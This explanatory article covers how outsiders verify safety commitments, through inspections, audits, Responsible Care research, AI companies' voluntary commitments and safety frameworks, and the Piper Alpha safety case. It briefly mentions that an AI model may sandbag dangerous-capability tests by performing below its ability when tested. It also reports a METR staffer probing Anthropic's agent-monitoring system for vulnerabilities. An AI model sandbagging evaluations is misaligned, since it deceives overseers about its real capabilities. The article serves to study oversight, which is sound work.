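# External verification of safety commitments: inspection, audit and how organisations respond

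## What it means for an outsider to check a safety commitment

Organisations that run dangerous technology make safety commitments, which are statements that they will follow a given safety rule, whether or not the law requires it. External verification means that an outsider establishes from evidence, rather than from the organisation's word, whether it kept such a commitment. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists financial services, cybersecurity, nuclear power, oil and gas, and aviation among the fields where outside reviews of compliance are common. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have only begun to allow such reviews.

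Suppose the managers of two chemical plants each promise not to start up until someone has tested the relief valve, which opens automatically to keep a vessel from bursting when the pressure gets too high. At one plant, the only evidence of the test is the manager's word. At the other, the technician records the date, the valve's serial number and the pressure at which it opened. An inspector with a right of entry can pull that record, compare it with the start-up log, and put the valve on a test bench.

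The plant without records may be just as safe, and its technician may have tested the valve before every start-up for twenty years. But outsiders cannot distinguish it from a plant where the manager skips the test whenever a shipment is late, so the neighbours have no reason to trust one manager's promise more than the other's. The plant with records has greater auditability, which is the degree to which an activity leaves evidence that an outsider can use to judge compliance.

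An inspector needs both the record and the bench test to judge whether the managers kept their word and whether the vessel has protection. The record is evidence of whether the test came before the start-up, but even a record in perfect order may describe a test that nobody carried out. The bench test shows only whether the valve works today, and a valve that opens correctly may have gone untested for years.

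The people who carry out a safety rule know more about whether it is followed than the people who depend on it, including others in the same organisation. A technician knows whether a test took place, but the shift supervisor knows only what the technician reported, and the plant manager knows only what the supervisor passed on. The board of directors may know little more than the insurer. Homewood and colleagues describe the same pattern in AI companies. Customers, governments, competitors and the public cannot see whether staff follow the company's safety policy, and often neither can senior management, the board, or employees who work on something else.

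### Who looks, at what, and by what right

Outsiders and insiders can check in several ways whether an organisation is keeping a safety commitment. The methods differ in who checks, what they examine, and what gives them the right to examine it.

| Check | Who looks | At what | By what authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Someone with a right to look, such as a government inspector or an insurer's engineer | The site, system or activity itself | Law, contract or the organisation's own instructions |
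| Audit | An auditor, from inside or outside | Records, processes and claims, against stated criteria | Law, contract or a mandate from the board |
| Certification | An independent certifier | The results of tests, inspections and audits | An application from the organisation, under the rules of a scheme |
| Peer review | Practitioners from comparable organisations | The way their counterparts work | Membership of a common body, or an invitation |
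| Public scoring | Researchers or campaigners | Whatever the organisation has published | None beyond the freedom to read and comment |

Most of these words have formal definitions in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from two international standards bodies. An inspector may judge an object against detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, against general ones. An auditor needs the requirements fixed before the audit starts, because they determine which information to collect. Certification is a statement that somebody issues on the basis of an examination, and ISO/IEC note that it gives no legal guarantee by itself. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency, note that an inspection generally demonstrates the conformity only of the items inspected, or of the batch from which the sample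 came.

ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation. Verifying a claim means confirming that it is true, and the term suits claims about events that have already happened. Validating a claim means confirming that it is plausible for some intended future use. Safety commitments are mostly promises about the future, so an inspector can verify them only once there has been an occasion to keep or break them. The valve promise can be verified after each start-up. A promise to shut the plant down if the reactor ever develops a certain fault cannot be verified until the fault appears. Until then, the inspector can only judge whether the operators have the means, the instructions and the practice to keep it.

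Checks can also be classified by the checker's relation to the organisation. In a first-party check, the organisation checks itself. A check is still first-party if the organisation hires a consultant to do its internal audit and controls the work. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a customer who sends engineers to inspect a plant before signing a supply contract. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the organisation and has no such interest.

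Government inspectors fit awkwardly into this scheme. ISO/IEC classes regulators who protect consumers and the public as second parties because they represent users. Writers on AI tend to use the terms more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, places British and American government institutes in the "third-party" ecosystem alongside private evaluators. In this more common sense, a third party is any checker who is neither the organisation nor its customer. This usage is convenient, but it gives the same label to officials who have a right to enter and auditors who need an invitation.

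Outsiders can score a company's safety commitments without being invited in, but this limits what they can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted largely from older high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Grading only the policies affects the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of safety practice, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company may score badly because it documents little, that a careless one may score well because its documents are good, and that outsiders cannot tell which is which without independent auditing.

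### Keeping the rule and having the right rule

Suppose the inspector finds everything in order at the plant with records. The technician tested the valve before every start-up, and it opened at the right pressure each time. But the valve is too small to release gas as fast as a runaway reaction would produce it, so the vessel can still burst even though the managers have kept their promise in full.

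Homewood and colleagues distinguish between a compliance review, which checks whether an organisation follows its rules, and an adequacy review, which checks whether the rules, and the way people put them into practice, are enough to deal with the risk. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the gap between the two with a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however faithfully the manufacturer meets the standard.

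For a compliance review, the checker needs the rule, the records and some access to the people and equipment. For an adequacy review, the checker has to understand the hazard, and experts may disagree about how much protection is enough. An adequacy review is easier when the organisation has written a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, because the reviewer then has specific reasoning to challenge. A plant can also fail a compliance review but pass an adequacy review. If its own rule demands a test before every start-up when an annual test would be enough, it can break the rule without adding much danger.

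Readers can easily mistake a clean compliance review for a finding of safety, and an organisation can encourage this mistake by promising little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before releasing its system. An auditor could confirm the claim, but the public would learn almost nothing. They therefore want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements.

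*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) asks whether a policy would keep risk acceptable if the company adhered to it (effectiveness), whether the company will adhere to it (adherence), and whether third parties can give assurance on both points (assurance). A policy may do well on the first two and still fail on the third, as the plant without records does. The paper suggests that either outside researchers answering a survey or auditors with confidential documents and access to key staff could apply the same criteria, though the auditors would have far more evidence.

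Homewood and colleagues use "review" for an outsider's check of a company against a voluntary standard, often one the company has set for itself. They associate "audit" with legal obligations, more formal procedure and higher confidence. Other writers use "audit" for both.

### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

AI companies make promises like the one about the valve. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the state of the art, which Brundage and colleagues define as no more than a year behind it. Many such companies have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies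 agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

Alaga and colleagues find that these documents usually have four parts. The company identifies ways its systems could lead to catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. It describes the tests that would reveal a dangerous capability. It names the safeguards it will have in place at each level of capability, and often a level at which it must stop. Finally, it explains how it will hold itself to these commitments. A typical commitment is therefore that if tests show a certain capability, the company will not release the system until the corresponding safeguards are ready.

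Outsiders can easily check some of these commitments using public information. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Stelling and colleagues could see the omission from outside the company. Most commitments are harder to check, for several reasons.

Outsiders have difficulty checking a safety commitment partly because the evidence is inside the company. Test results, approval records and decisions to override a warning are internal documents, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers may run some dangerous systems only internally, leaving outsiders no product to try. Some of the secrecy is also justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because malicious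 actors could use some of it and other parts are commercially sensitive. That argument is partly self-interested, but Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, accept that many details are legitimately confidential.

An AI model, unlike a relief valve, may also behave differently because it is being tested. It may perform below its ability on a test for dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and a checker who sees only the score could miss it.

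The company also wrote the rule it is being checked against, and can rewrite it. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but it means a reviewer has to establish which version was in force on the day in question. Stelling and colleagues observe that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat from the commitment.

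There have been few outside checks on compliance with safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to the newness of most frameworks, the scarcity of public information and the lack of any standardised external audit. Where outsiders have had access, their work can resemble inspection more than document review. In March 2026, for example, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

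In a newer arrangement, an outside assessor called an embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an extended period with access to internal systems. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Its stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own understanding.

### From the requirement to the response

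Whether an outsider's check changes anything depends on a chain of conditions, and the valve is enough to show them.

An external check starts with a requirement specific enough that an inspector can tell whether it was broken, such as "test the relief valve before start-up". A requirement to "maintain pressure equipment appropriately" leaves the manager and the inspector to argue over what it means. The inspector then needs access to the record, the valve and preferably the technician. The inspector also needs to be able to recognise a doubtful record, and to be independent enough of the plant to report it. Inspections need to be frequent enough too, since an inspector who visits every ten years learns little about start-ups that happen every month. A failed check must have a consequence that the manager wants to avoid more than the delay the test would have caused. The result also depends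 on how people at the plant respond, since they may test the valve or just get better at filling in the form.

Laws can create or strengthen several of these links, for instance by giving inspectors a right of entry or imposing fines for false records. Without such laws, the organisation under inspection usually decides how strong each link is.

The links depend on one another, so a strong one does not make up for a weak one. Apollo Research tests AI models for covert disobedience. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. It also warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the developer gives their findings little weight in its decisions. Brundage and colleagues worry about readers treating all audits alike, and propose AI Assurance Levels, which grade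 how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

Within days of OpenAI announcing its embedded assessors in November 2026, a dispute began over their access. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

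## What becomes of safety promises that nobody outside can check

Outsiders learn little from a safety promise they cannot check, because a careless company can make the same promise as a careful one.

Suppose that announcing a safety rule earns a company $3 million a year in goodwill from customers and regulators, and that following the rule costs $2 million. If nobody can check, a company that announces the rule gains $3 million by ignoring it and $1 million by following it. If outsiders can check, and give goodwill only to companies that follow the rule, a company that ignores it gains nothing and one that follows it still gains $1 million. The example leaves out the cost of an accident, which may give a company its own reason to follow the rule, but outsiders still cannot tell which companies are persuaded by that reason.

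Economists call this problem a market for lemons, after the used-car trade, where buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will not pay extra for the sound one. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), apply the idea to codes of conduct that industries write for themselves. Poor performers may join to hide among good ones, and members may adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive part. The code then becomes what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". It makes firms look alike, when outsiders could have learned something from how each one responded to public pressure on its own. After an accident, any member can also cite its membership as evidence that it was not negligent.

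A company that writes its own safety rule can change it or interpret it loosely, for instance by calling whatever safeguards it has "adequate". If it breaks the rule, nobody outside finds out, so it risks no penalty.

### Responsible Care without outside checks

The American chemical industry relied for more than a decade on safety promises that outsiders could not check. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to polls cited by King and Lenox. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company with a good record could not repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

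The six codes of the Chemical Manufacturers Association's Responsible Care programme contained over 100 management practices but set no performance levels. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No third party had to verify the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

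King and Lenox could test the programme because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not they belong to a trade body. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

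King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a simple total of pounds emitted would treat phosgene, a chemical weapon, the same as methanol. Each weight is the inverse of the quantity at which an accidental spill triggers a legal duty to act. This quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. A facility's total, E, is the sum of weight times pounds over all the chemicals. For each sector and year, they estimated E*, the total expected from a facility with the same number of employees. The standardised difference between E and E* shows whether a facility is dirtier or cleaner than its peers. They averaged these scores across each firm's facilities, weighted by size, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

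Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their peers. This second result was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, because the estimate then depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They are therefore more confident that membership did no good than that it did harm. Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large reductions. But non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not.

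Members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The comparison also has a selection problem, because firms chose whether to join. A firm that found its pollution hard to cut might have joined for advice, which would make the programme look worse than it was. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, raises this objection and looks for reasons to join that are unrelated to the plant under study. If Dow Chemical faces pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for instance, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, but Dow's plant in Louisiana has no new reason of its own to pollute less, so a change there can more plausibly be attributed to the programme. The published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013),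 covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and also found worse pollution at members' plants than at comparable ones.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, before the programme required outside certification. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents.

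This is the best evidence in the chemical industry's record that an unchecked promise can change behaviour. One explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion stops production, injures the firm's own workers and is obvious to the neighbours, so managers have good reason to use any advice on preventing one. King and Lenox note that routine emissions hurt a chemical firm mainly through the industry's reputation. A firm that cuts its emissions bears the full cost but shares the benefit with its competitors.

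Membership seems to have helped firms' reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had founded its programme. This could be because outsiders believed the programme prevented accidents, or because they gave members credit for a promise they could not check.

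### What changed when auditors arrived

In 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring certification by independent auditors. Researchers could then compare the same programme with and without outside checks.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, so that a new law or technology affecting both groups would not count as an effect of certification. They found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the likelihood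 or severity of accidents.

These results count against the idea that any outside check will improve safety. They are weaker evidence about checks on safety or pollution themselves, because the auditors did not examine those directly. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, auditors visited headquarters and a sample of facilities to see whether the company had a system for setting, assessing and meeting its goals. The standard did not require any particular level of emissions, and companies had to renew their certificates only every three years. A company could therefore pass by having such a system, without reducing its emissions.

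The law had also changed in the meantime. According to the same draft, government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Plants outside the programme therefore already had to do much of what the auditors checked, so certification could make less difference. And if members had already reduced their accidents in the 1990s, they had fewer left to prevent.

Responsible Care still runs on this model. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Members' emissions also fell in the 1990s. Without figures for comparable non-members, nobody can tell how much of the recent cut is due to the programme.

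### Who keeps a promise to police itself

Government inspectors can affect whether a company keeps a voluntary promise even when they are not there to check it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. They examined which of the facilities that had committed to police themselves went on to improve their compliance.

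Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel explain the second result by arguing that managers who volunteer are more likely to believe in the commitment, and that a threat can weaken this motive. A manager who signs up to get rid of an inspector has less reason to follow through once the inspector has gone.

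Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to carry out their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on managers' sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement by deterrence. In a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution at facilities that committed to self-policing. They found a strong effect at facilities with clean records and no evidence of one at the others.

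Regulators could therefore have used the commitment as a sign of good conduct, but only in combination with their own inspection records. Toffel and Short also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities. This saves effort at the reliable ones, but it also removes some of the surveillance that makes facilities keep their word. A regulator without earlier inspection records would not know which facilities it could safely scrutinise less.

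Frontier AI developers have no comparable history of inspections, so outsiders have had to rely largely on what the companies publish.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

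Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator that the documents showed the company had met. The mean score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

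The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The mean score here was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, not that they found a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, so they may have had few model weights to protect. The researchers may also have missed documents, since companies put some of them deep in their websites and take others down.

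A point is also weak evidence of a company's actual practice. Wang and colleagues used only material published by the companies and excluded journalism, leaks and outside analysis. They did this partly for fairness, since each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. But, as with the grades for safety frameworks, a company with good documents could outscore one with better practice.

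The wording of the promises made them harder to score. The companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean giving them a veto over releases or a larger budget. The scope also changed between the first two rounds, from models more powerful than anything the industry had released in July to models more powerful than the company's own best in September. Under the July wording, a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover.

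Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed anything, because a company might have done the same without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Outsiders would still need a way to check the report.

The scores describe practice up to December 2024, and companies have since published many more documents. Stelling and colleagues graded companies' safety frameworks in 2025, but their grades do not update the scores because they measure the quality of the companies' policies rather than whether companies kept these commitments.

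### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew one of the firmest promises an AI company had made. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that the company had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures.

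Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it, and that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

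The argument from competition is that if one company pauses, its rivals will build the dangerous systems anyway, and the company that cared enough to pause will lose its influence over how the industry develops. This is a serious argument, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had several strong competitors. A promise to pause matters most when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage, which happens mainly because rivals carry on. If competition is a sufficient reason to drop the promise, outsiders should not have relied on it much in the first place.

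*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post explaining the change to Anthropic's policy, drew an exchange about whether the company had been "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. One participant admitted that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy this way more than a dozen times and had told the commenter to hold the company to the commitment.

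Anthropic changed its promise openly. It published and announced the new version, so anyone could compare the two texts. Outside inspection of the company's compliance would not have prevented the change, because a company that is free to change a rule can avoid breaking it, leaving an inspector no violation to report.

The replacement puts more weight on explanation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, an appendix on commitments related to competitors, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and a series of "Risk Reports", with provisions on how to select external reviewers and what access to give them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments that it itself finds reasonable. With enough access, outsiders could have seen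 whether Anthropic paused training. But whether an argument for continuing is good enough is a matter of judgement, and much will depend on who the reviewers are and what happens when they disagree with the company.

Anthropic has revised the policy again since then. Anthropic's own page on it shows an update on 26 May 2026.

### What can hold a company to its own rules

A company's own rules can still affect its behaviour without an inspector. King and Lenox describe several ways this might happen in a trade body. Chief executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, even in private. Engineers who work under a code for years may come to see it as part of doing the job properly, and firms can copy methods that have worked elsewhere. The fall in accidents under Responsible Care suggests that some of these effects were real.

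Staff can also press a company to keep its promises. Employees who have told friends and critics that a policy is binding have their own reputations at stake, and managers who want to drop the policy have to face those employees. This may partly explain why a company would announce a change openly and give reasons, although this pressure did not prevent the change at Anthropic.

A stronger argument for voluntary rules is that companies can adopt them quickly. Anthropic published its first policy when legislators had barely begun to consider the risks it covered. Mowshowitz criticises the new version but credits the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and with the idea of a framework that later became part of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Companies can also correct a bad rule within weeks, though they can remove a good one just as quickly.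 Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and follow the same rules in several countries.

The most effective self-regulation has usually had some outside force behind it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. Twice, the institute passed its own assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less with one another. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that clear and impartial evaluation also appears to be necessary.

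King adds that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care. They could do that research only because the government already required chemical plants to report their emissions, whether or not they were members. They wrote in 2000 that a study like theirs would have been almost impossible in many other industries.

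## How a promise is turned into a requirement that can be inspected

An inspector can check a safety promise only if somebody has decided what evidence would show that the organisation kept it. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, call the resulting conditions audit criteria. Each criterion must be clear enough for an auditor to determine unambiguously whether the organisation met it, using evidence the auditor can obtain.

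Once a promise has criteria that can be inspected, a plant must act safely and also show that it did so to an inspector who was not there. If the rule requires a dated record, a technician who tests the relief valve but doesn't record the test is in breach, while a colleague who skips the test and fills in the form appears to comply.

How hard it is to turn a promise into a requirement that can be inspected depends on who has to prove what. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares an audit to a statistical test, which keeps its starting assumption unless the evidence against it is strong enough. If an inspector assumes that a plant tested its valve, a missing record may not be enough to show that the test was skipped. If the inspector assumes that the plant didn't test it, a missing record means the plant fails. The first approach will pass some plants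 that skipped the test, and the second will fail some that did the test but lost the record. Where a mistake could kill people, there is a good case for making the operator prove compliance, because the risk of an explosion at a plant that was wrongly passed is worse than the loss of a few days' production at one that was wrongly failed.

### Four forms of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, specifies what equipment the firm must use or what steps it must take. A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. The safety case is a fourth form, in which the operator has to persuade the regulator that the whole system is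 safe enough.

| Form of rule | Example for a pressure vessel | What the inspector checks | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Fit a relief valve of a stated size and test it before start-up | The valve and the test record | A hazard that the authors of the rule did not foresee |
| Performance-based | Keep the pressure below a stated limit | The readings and the accuracy of the gauge | A danger that has not yet affected the readings |
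| Management-based | Analyse what could go wrong, write procedures and follow them | The analysis, the procedures and the records of their use | A poor analysis that staff follow faithfully |
| Safety case | Show with evidence that the risk of a burst is acceptably low | Whether the argument holds and the plant matches it | An error that neither operator nor reviewer notices |

Prescriptive rules are the easiest to inspect. Someone with a tape measure and modest training can check whether a valve is the right size. But the same rule may require too much at one plant and too little at another, and a firm that has to buy a particular device has little reason to look for a better one.

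Performance rules avoid these problems if the regulator can measure the result. A regulator can measure smoke from a chimney every day, but a catastrophe may be so rare that its absence is little evidence of safety. A plant with a 1% chance of a major explosion each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. A plant ten times safer has about a 99% chance, so ten years without an explosion is only weak evidence that an inspector is looking at the safer plant.

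Coglianese and Lazer conclude that performance rules suit problems where results are easy to measure, and prescriptive rules suit industries where firms are similar and technology changes slowly. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds. This describes frontier AI development fairly well, since methods change quickly and the most worrying harms have not happened.

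American food inspection moved to management-based rules for similar reasons. Inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but processors sometimes have to ship perishable meat before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry firms to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A firm lists the hazards at each stage of processing and identifies the points where it can control them. At each point it sets a limit, decides how to monitor it and says what it will do if the limit is exceeded. It also keeps records for the inspector.

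Because the firm chooses the limits, the inspector has to check both whether the plant stays within them and whether they are adequate. The department had inspectors in every meat plant, but Coglianese and Lazer report that they could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review the plans themselves. Inspectors from a different agency, which covers fish processors, looked at one product line per visit. About half the time that line was not running, so they could only read the paperwork.

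Management-based rules can also discourage firms from learning about their own hazards. Coglianese and Lazer give an example in which a study has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to the firm. The study's expected value is $100,000, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a $2 million safety measure that the regulator will force the firm to adopt, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm will not do the study voluntarily. If the law requires a study, the firm has reason to keep it shallow or to leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to notice.

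Massachusetts required factories to plan reductions in toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. A state-authorised planner had to certify each plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. This approach works when planning reveals savings that the firm had overlooked. When safety costs money, as Coglianese and Lazer expect it usually will, the regulator has to check both the plan and what the firm does with it. In a later work, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judge that such methods can bring improvements but are not reliable enough to be society's main protection.

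### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Britain's offshore oil regulators tried detailed rules before safety cases. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) traces the change to a series of accidents. After Parliament extended oil and gas licensing offshore in 1964, the government instructed companies to follow an industry code. Then the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in 1965, killing thirteen people, and an inquiry recommended rules with the force of law. Parliament passed an Act in 1971, but officials took until 1980 to issue the eleven sets of regulations under it. The rules on controlling wells came last, four years after the Piper field had begun production.

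On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men. Gas had escaped after workers started up equipment on which maintenance was unfinished. The platform's permit-to-work system, meant to keep each shift informed of what the last one had taken out of service, had failed. The explosion disabled the fire controls, and two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump oil and gas into pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha.

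Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, called the government's inspections of the platform "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. Inspectors had visited in June 1987 and June 1988, the month before the explosion. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) quotes his finding that they had missed clear and easily discovered deficiencies, and that the inspectorate was understaffed and poorly guided. Those failings do not count against prescriptive rules as such, because an inspectorate with enough staff might have found the deficiencies under the old regulations.

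Cullen objected to the rules themselves because they encouraged a compliance mentality, in which managers met each requirement but did not look for the hazards of their own platform. The rules were also poorly suited to hazards that arise when one component affects another. For example, a regulation can require a fire pump, and an inspector can confirm that it is there and runs, but neither step establishes whether the pump will survive an explosion in the next module. Cullen thought that officials could not write a code covering every such combination, and that the operator had to remain responsible for managing safety.

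He recommended that each operator submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator. The HSE would take over policing safety from the Department of Energy, which had also licensed oil production. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations.

A safety case starts from a claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. An operator might claim that a gas leak on the platform will not kill people in the living quarters. This could rest on four smaller claims:

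- Nobody will start equipment that another shift has taken apart.
- The fire systems will still work after an explosion.
- Neighbouring platforms will stop pumping as soon as they learn of a fire.
- The crew can reach a refuge and then leave the platform.

Completed permits and an inspector's own observation of a shift handover might support the claim about equipment, and an engineering study of blast damage might support the claim about the fire systems. The reviewer looks for claims without enough evidence and for events that would defeat several claims at once. On Piper Alpha, for example, one explosion started the fire and disabled the means of fighting it.

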